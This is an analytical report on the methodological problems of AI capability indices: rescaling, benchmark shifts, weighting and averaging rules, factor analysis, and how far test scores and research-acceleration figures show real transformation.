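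The error shrinks as capability grows. With b = 1 and exponential growth, the slope falls to 1.1 at I = 10. But Jafari and colleagues set their index to zero on a reference date, when its logarithm is undefined. Just after that date, the measured slope is close to 0 whatever the true exponent, because the index rises by enormous percentages while its absolute growth rate hardly changes. Suppose a quantity equals 1 on the reference date and grows with p = 1.5, and the index is that quantity minus 1. The measured slope then passes 1 only after the index rises above 2 (own calculation). Choosing another reference date would change the result.

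Other rescalings cause larger errors. An index that rises linearly over time has a slope of 0 on this test, but its exponential has a slope of 1. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of Epoch AI's index, so the same steady progress could be far below the threshold or exactly on it, depending on which scale is used. With a single benchmark, a monotone rescaling of the loss can turn the index into any increasing function of itself, so the claim of invariance fails in general. Jafari and colleagues could repair the test by using a quantity with a true zero, such as hours or dollars, but the result would then apply only to that quantity.

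### What survives rescaling

Jafari and colleagues are right that changing the unit or zero can't create or remove a true divergence. Neither can any increasing rescaling that keeps finite values finite and sends infinity to infinity. The hyperbolic curve 10/(10 − t) becomes infinite at year 10, and so does its natural logarithm, although the logarithm is only 4.6 at year 9.9 and 16.2 half a minute before year 10 (own calculation).

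Finite data can never show that an index will become infinite at a finite date. If an index I equals 10/(10 − t), where t is time in years, it grows without limit as t approaches 10. But the rescaled index 10 − 10/I equals t, so it rises in a straight line and reaches only 10 at that date. The rescaling keeps all the observations in the same order. Before year 10, one observer could plot the original index and another the rescaled one, and both would describe every observation correctly. Choosing between the two plots would require a reason to prefer one scale.

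Some comparisons of speed don't need an interval scale. If a company releases a model in June that matches one its rival released in January, it is five months behind on every scale. An observer could check whether such lags are growing or shrinking without deciding how large any step in ability was.

A sudden change of speed also remains visible after smooth rescaling. If capability suddenly starts to rise twice as fast, its speed doubles on any smooth increasing scale, because the rescaling multiplies the speeds just before and just after the change by the same factor. A gradual acceleration can disappear, as when a logarithm turns an exponential into a straight line. The objection that acceleration depends on the choice of scale is therefore weaker against a sudden change than against a gradual one.

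### Did AI progress accelerate in 2024?

Epoch AI reports an apparent break of this kind. Like Ho and colleagues, it fitted a line with one bend to the frontier, but it used data from December 2021 to December 2025 and compared the result with a single straight line. The best-fitting bend was again in April 2024, when the rate of progress rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. One standard criterion favoured the bent line by a factor of 13.5, and a stricter one by 5.7. When Epoch AI resampled its 17 frontier models, the first criterion favoured the bent line about 90 percent of the time and the second about 80 percent. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold.

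The range for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024, ending before the first reasoning models came out in September. Those models could still be the cause, because a line that can bend but not jump has to start rising early to reach a group of much better models.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed for a jump when it compared eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite, on four measures. It fitted each curve to earlier data and checked how well the curve predicted the following six months. Three of the four measures showed an acceleration: the index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, and a combined mathematics scale. The best description was one line for reasoning models and another for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well,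 so the data do not establish that the change was abrupt.

Lewis's rival explanation is that a change in the tests could have made steady progress look faster. Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, and most tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which is what reasoning models do best. Suppose reasoning improves by 2 units a year and other skills by 0.5. A scale that weights the two equally rises by 1.25 a year. If new tests raise the weight of reasoning to 80 percent, the scale rises by 1.7 a year, although neither skill has sped up (own illustration).

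In Epoch AI's data, Lewis found that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, or about twice as steep without the penalty on extreme values. So the tests changed at about the same time as the trend did, although steeper slopes alone would not create a false acceleration if the index estimated them correctly.

METR's suite could have a similar problem. Roughly the easiest quarter of its tasks are mostly single software actions, and most of the rest are longer projects. Progress sped up around the time models moved from the first group to the second. A long project requires many correct actions in a row, so it may separate models more sharply. If a project takes ten independent actions, increasing the reliability of each from 90 to 95 percent raises the chance of finishing from 35 to 60 percent (own illustration).

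A test on Claude Opus 4.6 supports this suspicion. Changing its failures on short tasks to successes lowered its estimated time horizon by about 25 percent. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it falls to 50 percent at a shorter task length. An estimate that drops when a model does better suggests that one logistic curve does not fit both groups of tasks. If the two groups distort METR's trend in the same direction as the new benchmarks distort Epoch AI's index, the agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence than it seems.

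The fourth measure in Epoch AI's comparison, based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Lewis notes that it is a single benchmark with a fairly shallow slope, so the lack of a break fits his explanation. Epoch AI points out that WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. Epoch AI also has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably.

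Three checks could help separate a real acceleration from a change in the tests:

- Researchers could run models from 2023 on newer benchmarks, and newer models on any older benchmarks that still separate them, then refit the index on this common set. A break that remained would be hard to blame on new tests.
- METR could estimate its trend from the longer projects alone, or fit separate slopes for short and long tasks. If the break disappeared, the join between the two groups probably caused it.
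- Epoch AI could look separately at models that do not reason at length. If the new tests had stretched the whole scale, these models should seem to speed up too. If the tests mainly favour reasoning, they should not.

Lewis did not refit the index on older and newer benchmarks separately, because the smaller data sets might be too noisy to show a real break. Ho and colleagues ran a related check on benchmarks released since 2024. Models scored only 0.12 units higher on tests for which AI companies publish results than on other tests. That is about 3 points on the published index by this report's conversion, and chance could easily explain the difference. The result counts against heavy inflation from companies tuning their models to particular tests, but the check doesn't compare newer tests with older ones.

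The evidence supports a real acceleration on the mathematics and programming tests that AI companies have worked hardest on, but it doesn't establish that AI ability in general sped up. Epoch AI warns that AI may not have improved as quickly on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Lewis calls his own explanation far from conclusive, because benchmarks could have become more discriminating while the index still measured progress correctly.

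The same question affects more recent claims. Globaia reports that METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled in speed. The benchmark trend in that assessment uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, so this part of the evidence depends on how that version spaces models on its scale.

### Could AI have a better scale?

Epoch AI defends its index as linear, saying that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, though other things people care about may not rise in proportion. People's impressions do not clearly support this. In the analysis by Ho and colleagues, the step from an early GPT-3 model to GPT-4 was 0.6 units and the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was 1.0, yet many people found the second step less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that frequent releases in between made it feel smaller, or that the data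 on early models were too sparse. Either could be true, but then impressions are a poor test of whether the scale is linear.

A better argument for the index is that it rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute and with the logarithm of METR's horizon. These simple relationships make the index useful for prediction, but they don't show that its spacing is the right one. Within a family of models, doubling the compute adds about 0.12 units of capability C, which is the same as multiplying e^C by about 1.12 (own calculation). Both rules are equally simple, and nothing in the data makes C a more natural scale than e^C.

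The index would have a clearer meaning if all benchmark questions had the same slope, because one extra unit would then multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question. *Messier* uses a model of this kind, called a Rasch model. Epoch AI's benchmarks have different slopes, so one unit multiplies the odds by 2.7 on a benchmark of slope 1 and by 7.4 on one of slope 2 (own calculation). Lewis accepts that researchers might be able to select questions that fit a Rasch model. They would then have an interval scale for the ability to answer those questions, but not necessarily for mathematical ability or intelligence.

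Natural units such as hours and dollars avoid part of the problem. They have true zeros, so "the horizon doubled in four months" and "revenue tripled" are meaningful statements. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends checking the units first, and suggests tracking usage, economic effects or what people are willing to pay. Some aspects of AI progress can therefore be measured, but doubled revenue doesn't show that intelligence doubled, since customers might pay twice as much for a small improvement.

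A horizon measured in hours also depends on who was timed, but consistent timing matters more for the trend than the choice of people. Lewis reports that METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than the people it had hired to time the same tasks. If everyone in the study had been ten times faster, the horizons of Opus 4.5 and 4.6 would have been about 29 and 72 minutes, and their ratio would have stayed the same. But if faster people had timed only the long tasks, growth in the horizon would have looked slower than it was (own illustration).

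*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) explores whether an ability scale could have a true zero. It measures the difficulty of a sequence puzzle by how much information a reference AI model needs to describe the answer, and compares the results from different reference models. If ability has a true zero, changing the reference model should only multiply every ability by a constant, as when converting kelvin to rankine (a scale with Fahrenheit-sized degrees that starts at absolute zero). The line relating the two sets of abilities would then have to pass through zero. A high correlation isn't enough to show this, because Celsius and Fahrenheit readings correlate perfectly even though their zeros are at different temperatures. The paper presents its comparison of twelve models as a preliminary check.

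The history of thermometers is the best reason for optimism, because it shows that a scale that begins as a convention can become a real measurement. Lewis points out that neither mercury nor alcohol expands evenly as it warms, so thermometers that used them differed in the spacing of their degrees. Scientists could not look up the true temperature to see which was right, so they improved their instruments and theories together until thermodynamics provided a scale that did not depend on any particular liquid.

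AI research is at a much earlier stage. Mercury and alcohol thermometers differed only slightly in their readings, whereas Epoch AI's index grows linearly and METR's time horizon grows exponentially. Thermometer makers could also check new instruments against fixed reference points, the temperatures of melting ice and boiling water. AI benchmarks, by contrast, saturate within a few years, and their replacements are designed to distinguish between the models available at the time.

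## How weights and averaging change the verdict

Even with a perfect scale for each ability, someone building a composite index would still have to decide how to combine the scores. Suppose system A scores 90 for reasoning, 90 for knowledge and 10 for memory, while system B scores 60 for all three (these and all later figures for A and B are invented for illustration). With equal weights, A leads by 63 to 60. If memory counts for half and the other two for a quarter each, B leads by 60 to 50.

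### Weights as exchange rates

In a weighted average, the ratio of two weights determines how many points on one ability make up for a point lost on another. If a system loses one point of memory, its reasoning score has to rise by the weight of memory divided by the weight of reasoning to keep the total unchanged. That is one point if the weights are equal, and two if memory has twice the weight of reasoning.

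People often choose weights to express importance instead. In *Step 5*, a set of training slides for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Kovacic distinguishes this explicit importance from the implicit importance that comes from trade-offs. A panel might give reasoning and memory equal weights because it considers both essential. But under those weights, A could lose its last 10 points of memory, gain 10 points of reasoning, and keep its total of 63. Few people who think memory is essential would accept that trade-off.

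The rate also depends on the units. If an index gives equal weight to a test score in percent and a time horizon in hours, one extra hour is worth one percentage point. If the horizon is measured in minutes, an extra hour is worth 60 points with the same weights (own illustration). Taking logarithms makes the rate vary with the level. The United Nations did this for telephones and electricity in its Technology Achievement Index, the worked example in the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008). On a logarithmic scale, going from 10 to 20 telephones per hundred people counts as much as going from 30 to 60.

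Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. If every system scores between 88 and 92 for knowledge but between 10 and 60 for memory, differences in memory scores will largely determine the ranking.

### Can strength make up for weakness?

*Vote'n'Rank (2022)*, a proposal for ranking AI models with voting rules, raises the question of whether high performance on some tasks can compensate for low performance on another. An equally weighted arithmetic mean allows full compensation, so A could score zero for memory and still tie with B. The geometric mean, here the cube root of the product of the three scores, allows less, and A would need 27 points for memory to match B. If only the lowest score counts, A would need 60.

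| Rule | A | B | Reaches a threshold of 62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 63 | 60 | A |
| Arithmetic mean, half the weight on memory | 50 | 60 | Neither |
| Geometric mean | 43 | 60 | Neither |
| Harmonic mean | 25 | 60 | Neither |
| Minimum | 10 | 60 | Neither |

If a score of 62 defined the singularity, A would have reached it under only one of these five rules. Even that result is sensitive to the weights, because equal weighting gives memory 33 percent and A falls below 62 once memory has more than 35 percent.

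The equally weighted rules belong to one family, defined by raising each score to a power q, averaging the results and taking the qth root. The arithmetic mean has q = 1, the harmonic mean has q = −1, and the geometric mean is the limit as q approaches 0. As q falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the minimum score. A leads B only if q is above about 0.8, so lowering q slightly from the arithmetic mean's value of 1 reverses their order.

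The best reason to choose one averaging rule over another is how the abilities combine in use. Suppose the scores are chances of success. If each job needs only one of the three abilities, and the three kinds of job are equally common, A completes 63 percent of jobs and B 60 percent. If each job needs all three abilities, and they succeed or fail independently, A completes 8 percent and B 22 percent. The mean of 83 percent and the product of 14 percent in the table by Lara and colleagues differ for the same reason.

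### Choices made before the averaging

Index makers usually put the components on a common scale first. The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* describes a common method that gives the worst system 0, the best 100 and the others a score in proportion. If A and B are the only systems, A gets 100 for reasoning, 100 for knowledge and 0 for memory, B gets 0, 0 and 100, and A leads by 67 to 33. If system C is added with raw scores of 0 for reasoning, 0 for knowledge and 10 for memory, B's rescaled scores for reasoning and knowledge rise to 67, and B leads by 78 to 67. The ranking of A and B reverses even though C is no better than A on any component. The OECD warns that extreme values can become unintended benchmarks. Fixed end points prevent this, but index makers have to justify the ones they choose.

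Correlated components can also distort the result. If an index includes two memory tests that measure the same thing, A's scores become 90, 90, 10 and 10, which average 50. The duplicate has the same effect as giving memory half the total weight. A duplicate reasoning test would instead raise A's average to 70. The OECD advises index makers either to correct for correlation or to treat it as a feature of the subject and keep it.

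A missing score leaves even more room for choice. If nobody has tested A's memory, averaging its other two scores gives 90. Filling the gap with B's memory score gives 80, and filling it with zero gives 60. The true average is 63, so a company that knows its model has a poor memory benefits from leaving that result out, unless the index counts the missing score as zero.

Adding a component to the index later can reverse a verdict. If a new edition includes planning and A scores 20 on it, A's average drops from 63 to 52.5. An observer who had declared the threshold of 62 crossed would have to retract the verdict, even though A had not changed.

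### Tasks as voters

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares a benchmark to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Some benchmarks average each model's scores across tasks, while others use only the order of the models on each task and rank models by how often they win head-to-head comparisons.

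The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions for every possible set of votes. One condition is that the order of two candidates should depend only on how voters rank those two. Counting wins violates it. In an example by Zhang and Hardt with nine tasks, two models tie for first place with 10 wins each. A new model then joins. One of the leaders beats it on all nine tasks and the other on six, so the tie becomes a lead of 19 to 16, although their order on every task is unchanged. (Zhang and Hardt's fractions give 17 instead of 16, a slip that doesn't affect the order.)

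To test benchmarks that average scores, they mixed random labels into some tasks. This shrinks the gaps between models on a task without changing their order, so it affects the final ranking just as lowering the task's weight would. They searched for the mixture that changed the ranking most, and compared the size of that change with the benchmark's diversity, meaning how differently its tasks rank models. Across seven benchmarks, the correlation between the two was 0.96.

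The six tasks of the OpenLLM leaderboard disagreed strongly, with a diversity of 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the worst mixture reversed 54 percent of all pairs of models. SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, had a diversity of 0.13, and its worst mixture reversed only 12 percent of pairs. In both cases, a task could lose almost all its weight. But even when no task could lose more than half its weight, the worst mixture reversed 13 percent of OpenLLM's pairs and moved one of its 100 models by about 45 places.

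The example of A and B shows why diversity and stability conflict. Changing the weights can reverse the order of the two models only because A is better at reasoning and knowledge and B is better at memory. If A led on all three, no positive weights could put B ahead. But a benchmark whose tasks all rank models in the same order provides little more information than a single task.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues looked for conditions under which these problems disappear in *Beyond Arrow* (2026). They treated measures such as accuracy, response time and response length as voters ranking models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. On its formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of these three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two, so majority voting has no winner. They found such cycles in 51 of the test's 57 subjects, and in 44 subjects adding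 a model changed the order of other models.

They had searched for these cases, so the counts show that the problems are possible in most subjects, not that they are typical. Cycles can't occur if the models can be arranged along a line so that each measure ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. This condition held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures that Gordienko and colleagues tried. It is less likely to hold for an index that mixes very different things, such as reasoning ability and computing power.

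### Penalizing an uneven profile

Hendrycks and colleagues averaged their ten domains with equal weights and gave GPT-5 an AGI score of 57 percent. Fourati (2025) argues in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that a general intelligence needs adequate ability in every essential domain. He recalculated the score with the family of means described above, then averaged the results over all values of q from −1 to 1 to get a "coherence" score.

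| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (q = 1) | 27 | 58 |
| q = 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (q = 0) | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean (q = −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Average over q from −1 to 1 | 7 | 24 |

Fourati's arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is one point above the original total, but the geometric mean of 16 is a more important oddity. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, which would normally make the geometric mean zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, and the result depends on that number's size. With the original domain scores, a floor of 0.0001 percent gives a geometric mean of 15, and a floor of 1 percent gives 39. The higher floor also raises the coherence score to about 36 (own calculation). No test could tell an ability of 0.0001 percent from one of 1 percent, so neither the geometric mean of 16 nor the coherence score of 24 is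 a reliable measurement.

Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 percent for memory storage and matches GPT-5 on everything else. Its arithmetic mean would be only 3 points higher, but its geometric mean would rise from 15 to 54 (own calculation). That rise is appropriate if memory storage is a real bottleneck, but it greatly exaggerates the improvement if users can make up for poor storage with external notes.

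Versions of GPT-5 scored 10 to 18 percent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, and Fourati supports the coherence score by pointing out that this range is closer to 24 percent than to 58. This is weak evidence because a test percentage depends on how hard the designers made the questions, and scores on an easier test would have been closer to 58.

He also applied the method to 17 benchmarks and four models from 2025. Gemini 3 Pro came first under every rule in his range, but the order of the next two models depends on the rule. GPT-5.1 leads Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 58.2 to 56.5 in the arithmetic mean but trails by 39.7 to 42.3 in the geometric mean. A single test of understanding computer screens, on which GPT-5.1 scored 3.5 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36.2 percent, causes the reversal. Without it, GPT-5.1 leads in both means (own calculation).

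### The one-factor reply

Defenders of a single index can reply that real AI systems rarely look like A. If models that are good at one thing are usually good at everything else, the choice of weights hardly matters. Suppose two benchmarks have the same spread of scores and a correlation of 0.9. An index that weights them 80 to 20 and one that weights them 20 to 80 will have a correlation of 0.96. If the benchmarks' correlation were 0.3, the correlation between the two indices would be 0.68 (own calculation).

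Benchmark scores correlate strongly. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and of 0.68 even between benchmarks in different categories. A single factor also explains much of the variation between models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities (2026)* reports 75 percent for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks (2026)* reports almost 70 percent, with up to three factors larger than chance would produce. For people, the figure is typically 40 to 60 percent, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

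A single factor misses some patterns. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second, borderline significant component that separates out models that are good at working as agents but poor at vision and mathematics. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) supports a single general factor but finds that, after accounting for that factor, models that did well on a test of common sense tended to do worse on one of truthfulness.

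Averaging tasks into benchmark scores hides more variation. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index (2026)* found that the first component explained 67.1 percent of the variation between benchmarks but only 32.0 percent of that between individual tasks. Part of the drop is probably chance, since one task is a noisier measure than a whole benchmark. But the lower figure is more relevant to anyone asking whether a model can do a particular job.

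### Would the factor hold for different systems?

High correlations between benchmarks could come from including both old and new models in the sample. Among children aged 3 to 15, height correlates with vocabulary because older children are taller and know more words. Similarly, newer AI models are better than older ones at most things. Krakauer found that one factor explained 90 percent of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, and 77 percent after he removed the trend over time. So improvement over time accounts for only part of the pattern.

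Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in earlier studies appears to be a proxy for model size. Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences several separate abilities. It fitted data from the OpenLLM leaderboard better than the usual factor model and removed the dominant factor. A general factor may therefore show only that making models bigger improves them at everything.

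Krakauer thinks the general factor is already weakening as models specialize. On four benchmarks, it explained 92 percent of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024 but 64 percent among those released since September 2024. The later group has only four models, as he acknowledges, and several of the tests were close to saturation by then. After removing the general factor, he found that the remaining correlations between the five benchmarks were mostly negative and averaged −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialization hidden under the general factor. But removing a factor that weights five tests almost equally produces an average correlation of about −0.25 even if there are no trade-offs (own calculation).

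The models in these studies are also alike in that most use the same basic architecture, learn from overlapping internet text and come from companies that aim at the same benchmarks. Adding one unusual system can weaken the correlation between abilities. Suppose four models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 for reasoning and the same for memory, so that the two abilities correlate perfectly. Adding system A, which scores 90 for reasoning and 10 for memory, lowers the correlation to 0.22 (own calculation). AI that improves itself might well have an unusual profile, for example if it got better mainly at research whose results are easy to check.

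Factor analysis also cannot detect weaknesses that all models share. If every model scored zero for memory storage, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did, scores in that domain would not vary. A single factor could then explain all the variation in the other nine domains, even though every model lacked an essential ability.

The one-factor reply works better for rankings than for thresholds. Suppose every model's memory score is 50 points below its reasoning score. The two scores are then perfectly correlated, and every weighting ranks the models in the same order. But a model with 90 for reasoning and 40 for memory scores 80 overall if reasoning gets 80 percent of the weight, and 50 if it gets 20 percent. Whether it reaches a threshold of 62 therefore depends on the weights, despite the perfect correlation (own illustration).

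### Testing the verdict

The OECD recommends checking how a composite changes when its makers vary the components, the normalisation, the treatment of missing data, the weights and the aggregation rule. If every combination of weights is equally likely, A beats B in 61 percent of cases with an arithmetic mean and in 34 percent with a geometric mean. A reaches 62 in 58 percent of cases with the arithmetic mean and in 31 percent with the geometric mean. These percentages show how much the verdict depends on the aggregation rule, not how likely A is to be better, and they assume that extreme weights are as reasonable as moderate ones.

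Index makers could agree on limits for the weights and publish the resulting range of scores instead of a single total. If each of the three abilities must count for between 20 and 50 percent, A's arithmetic mean is between 50 and 74, and B's is always 60. Whether A meets a threshold of 62 then depends on the weights chosen within those limits, while B falls short under all of them.

GPT-5's AGI score would range from 41 to 75.5 percent if each of the ten domains had between 5 and 20 percent of the weight. GPT-4's would range from 13.5 to 42.5 percent. The ranges overlap slightly, but GPT-5 is ahead under every possible set of weights, because it scored at least as high as GPT-4 in each domain and higher in most (own calculation). The conclusion that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 is therefore much safer than the claim that it was 57 percent of the way to AGI.

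A minimum score for each component would limit how far high scores can make up for low ones, while keeping the average. Suppose a system must average at least 62 and score at least 50 for every ability. A fails on memory and B fails on the average, but a system with scores of 70, 70 and 55 passes. Each minimum needs a justification, and measurement error could easily explain the difference between a system that fails with 49 and one that passes with 50. The rule also becomes stricter with every component added. A system with an independent 95 percent chance of passing each minimum would pass three of them 86 percent of the time, but twenty only 36 percent of the time (own calculation). Minimum requirements therefore work best for a few abilities that a system demonstrably cannot do without.

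## Why a capability score does not measure transformation

Even if experts agreed on the scale, weights and minimum scores of a capability index, the index would measure only what AI systems can do on tests, whereas "transformative AI" refers to AI's effect on society. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) used the term for AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

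Karnofsky also gave a more detailed definition with three alternatives. One is about capability, since it requires AI that can do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 for about what human workers cost, so his term is not purely about effects. But this condition concerns paid work instead of test questions, and he included it because he thought such AI would probably transform the economy.

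Other writers call AI transformative if it changes society as much as electricity or the internal combustion engine did. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone proposed three levels of societal change in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) to separate these uses of the term. Narrowly transformative AI irreversibly changes one sector, transformative AI changes most important parts of life, and radically transformative AI changes them as drastically as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Karnofsky's rough definition matches only the highest level.

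A capability index measures a possible cause of transformation. The horsepower of the best steam engine in 1800 would have been a similar measure. Horsepower mattered to the Industrial Revolution, but someone who knew only that number could not have said how many mills had an engine.

### Between a model and its effects

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, separates the invention of a method from the products that use it, the early adoption of those products, and the slower adaptation of people and organizations. In his example, language models are the invention, code editors that use them are the products, and individuals who build simple apps with those editors are the early adopters. Capability indices mainly cover the first stage.

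He gives two reasons why tests of a model don't show whether a product is useful. The first is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is named after. AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers' work doesn't consist of answering bar exam questions. The second is the gap between being able to do a task and doing it reliably. Suppose (own illustration) a legal brief takes ten hours to write and four to check, and AI drafts nine out of ten correctly. A lawyer who checks every draft and rewrites the bad ones spends five hours per brief on average, so a 90 percent success rate only doubles the lawyer's speed.

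R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* describes a review of more than 500 studies of clinical AI, in which nearly half relied on exam-style questions and only 5 percent used real clinical data. The best model in 2025 scored 93 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 81.2 percent for human experts. Yet the best systems in the same index scored below 20 percent on a test of replicating astrophysics papers. Newer models may do better, but the gap shows how much a score can depend on whether the test involves answering questions or completing research.

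### From a delegated task to an explosion

AI that improves itself might avoid the delays of slow adoption, because AI companies could use it in their own research immediately. In September 2026, Narayanan described a chain from delegated tasks to automated tasks, automated processes, faster progress, self-improvement and finally an explosion. Each step needs different evidence (own analysis).

| Step | Evidence that would justify it |
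|---|---|
| Delegated tasks to automated tasks | AI completes a fixed set of tasks without help about as often as a human colleague would |
| Automated tasks to automated processes | AI takes whole projects from an idea to a tested result, including deciding what to try and noticing mistakes |
| Automated processes to faster progress | Progress exceeds its earlier trend by more than extra staff and chips can explain |
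| Faster progress to self-improvement | A better model speeds up work on its successor while other inputs stay constant |
| Self-improvement to an explosion | The feedback stays strong enough as easy improvements run out |

The most detailed public evidence on the first step comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) and an update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, and sorted the tasks by how long they would probably take a person. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks of two to four hours and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours.

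This is substantial progress towards automating tasks, but better models may not explain all of it. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Measuring progress on a fixed set of tasks would remove that doubt. People also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September report.

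The second step is further off. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 percent of those that involved launching them, and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If a project needed one task of each kind and success at each were independent, agents would complete all three without help 7 percent of the time (our illustration). Researchers also credited people with nearly all the central ideas behind OpenAI's recent models. The exception was pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra, where some said they had developed ideas together with the company's coding agent, Codex.

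On the third step, the companies' results differ. METR spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's work and estimated that the company was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as the trend from March 2024 to October 2025 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae, citing The Defiant, adds that METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI. Without AI's help, progress would then have been about 1.2 times as fast as before (own calculation). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the company's newest model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research.

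OpenAI is between the two. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on an internal version of Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI's figure since late 2024 is 14 points a year, so OpenAI's pace is 17 percent higher (own calculation). The different periods and versions of the index could explain part of that gap.

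Counts of activity are a poor substitute for these comparisons, because spending more on tokens does not amount to a discovery (Gear Live, 2026). By October, agents at OpenAI were doing 5.7 eight-hour workdays of work per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI points out that its computing power had also grown.

In software development outside the AI companies, a large rise in activity can lead to a much smaller rise in output. In September 2026, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. At those figures, developers did 2.2 times as much coding per release as before (own calculation). The extra work may have made each release better, which a count of releases doesn't measure.

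A survey at OpenAI comes closer to measuring what agents contribute to research. In it, 101 employees said what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's staff. In a separate question, it was 30 percent of the team's computing power. If a team's output is proportional to its staff, the first answer implies that agents make the team about 1.7 times as productive. If output is proportional to computing power, the second implies a factor of 1.4 (own calculation). Both are within the range of 1.4 to 2 from METR's earlier survey of technical workers. They are still opinions, and they are far from being evidence for the last two steps, which require the gains to produce further gains.

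### Time horizons on tests and at work

Forecasters have used scores on Epoch AI's index to estimate METR's time horizon beyond the range METR can measure. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares these estimates with work inside AI companies. At 80 percent success, he finds that they are 33 times the horizon for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times the horizon for Google's. For the leading model on 1 September, the estimate is 26.7 hours, which he puts at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This implies horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google (own calculation).

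OpenAI's published success rates are consistent with a horizon of this size. The table shows the horizon given by a logistic curve that passes through the two rates for each month, with each range of task lengths represented by its geometric midpoint (own calculation).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success at 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success at 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
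| Estimated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The gap is smaller at 50 percent success. If the horizon doubles with every 5 index points, GPT-6 Astra's index score implies a 50 percent horizon of about 38 hours. That is 17 times the October figure in the table, assuming GPT-6 Astra did most of the work (own calculation).

Naam's larger ratios are doubtful. Claude Fable 5 had the highest index score on 1 September, and the same conversion gives it a 50 percent horizon of about 20 hours. Its 80 percent horizon would have to be shorter, so the 26.7-hour figure must come from a much steeper conversion. The ratios of 33 and 41 are a better guide because they compare the companies' results with estimates for matching models.

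Even so, the two kinds of horizon measure different things. METR timed human experts on a set of tasks (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*), while OpenAI only estimated how long a person would need. If some tasks labelled as 15 minutes really take three hours, agents will fail more of the supposedly short tasks, and the 80 percent horizon will be too low.

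Real requests can also be impossible, for example because a file is missing or the idea doesn't work. If 15 percent of requests were impossible, agents would have to complete 94 percent of the others to succeed on 80 percent overall. If 20 percent were impossible, they would have to complete all the others, and the 80 percent horizon would be close to zero for any realistic agent (own illustration). People would also fail some of these requests. Without their success rate, nobody can tell how much of the gap reflects a weakness of AI.

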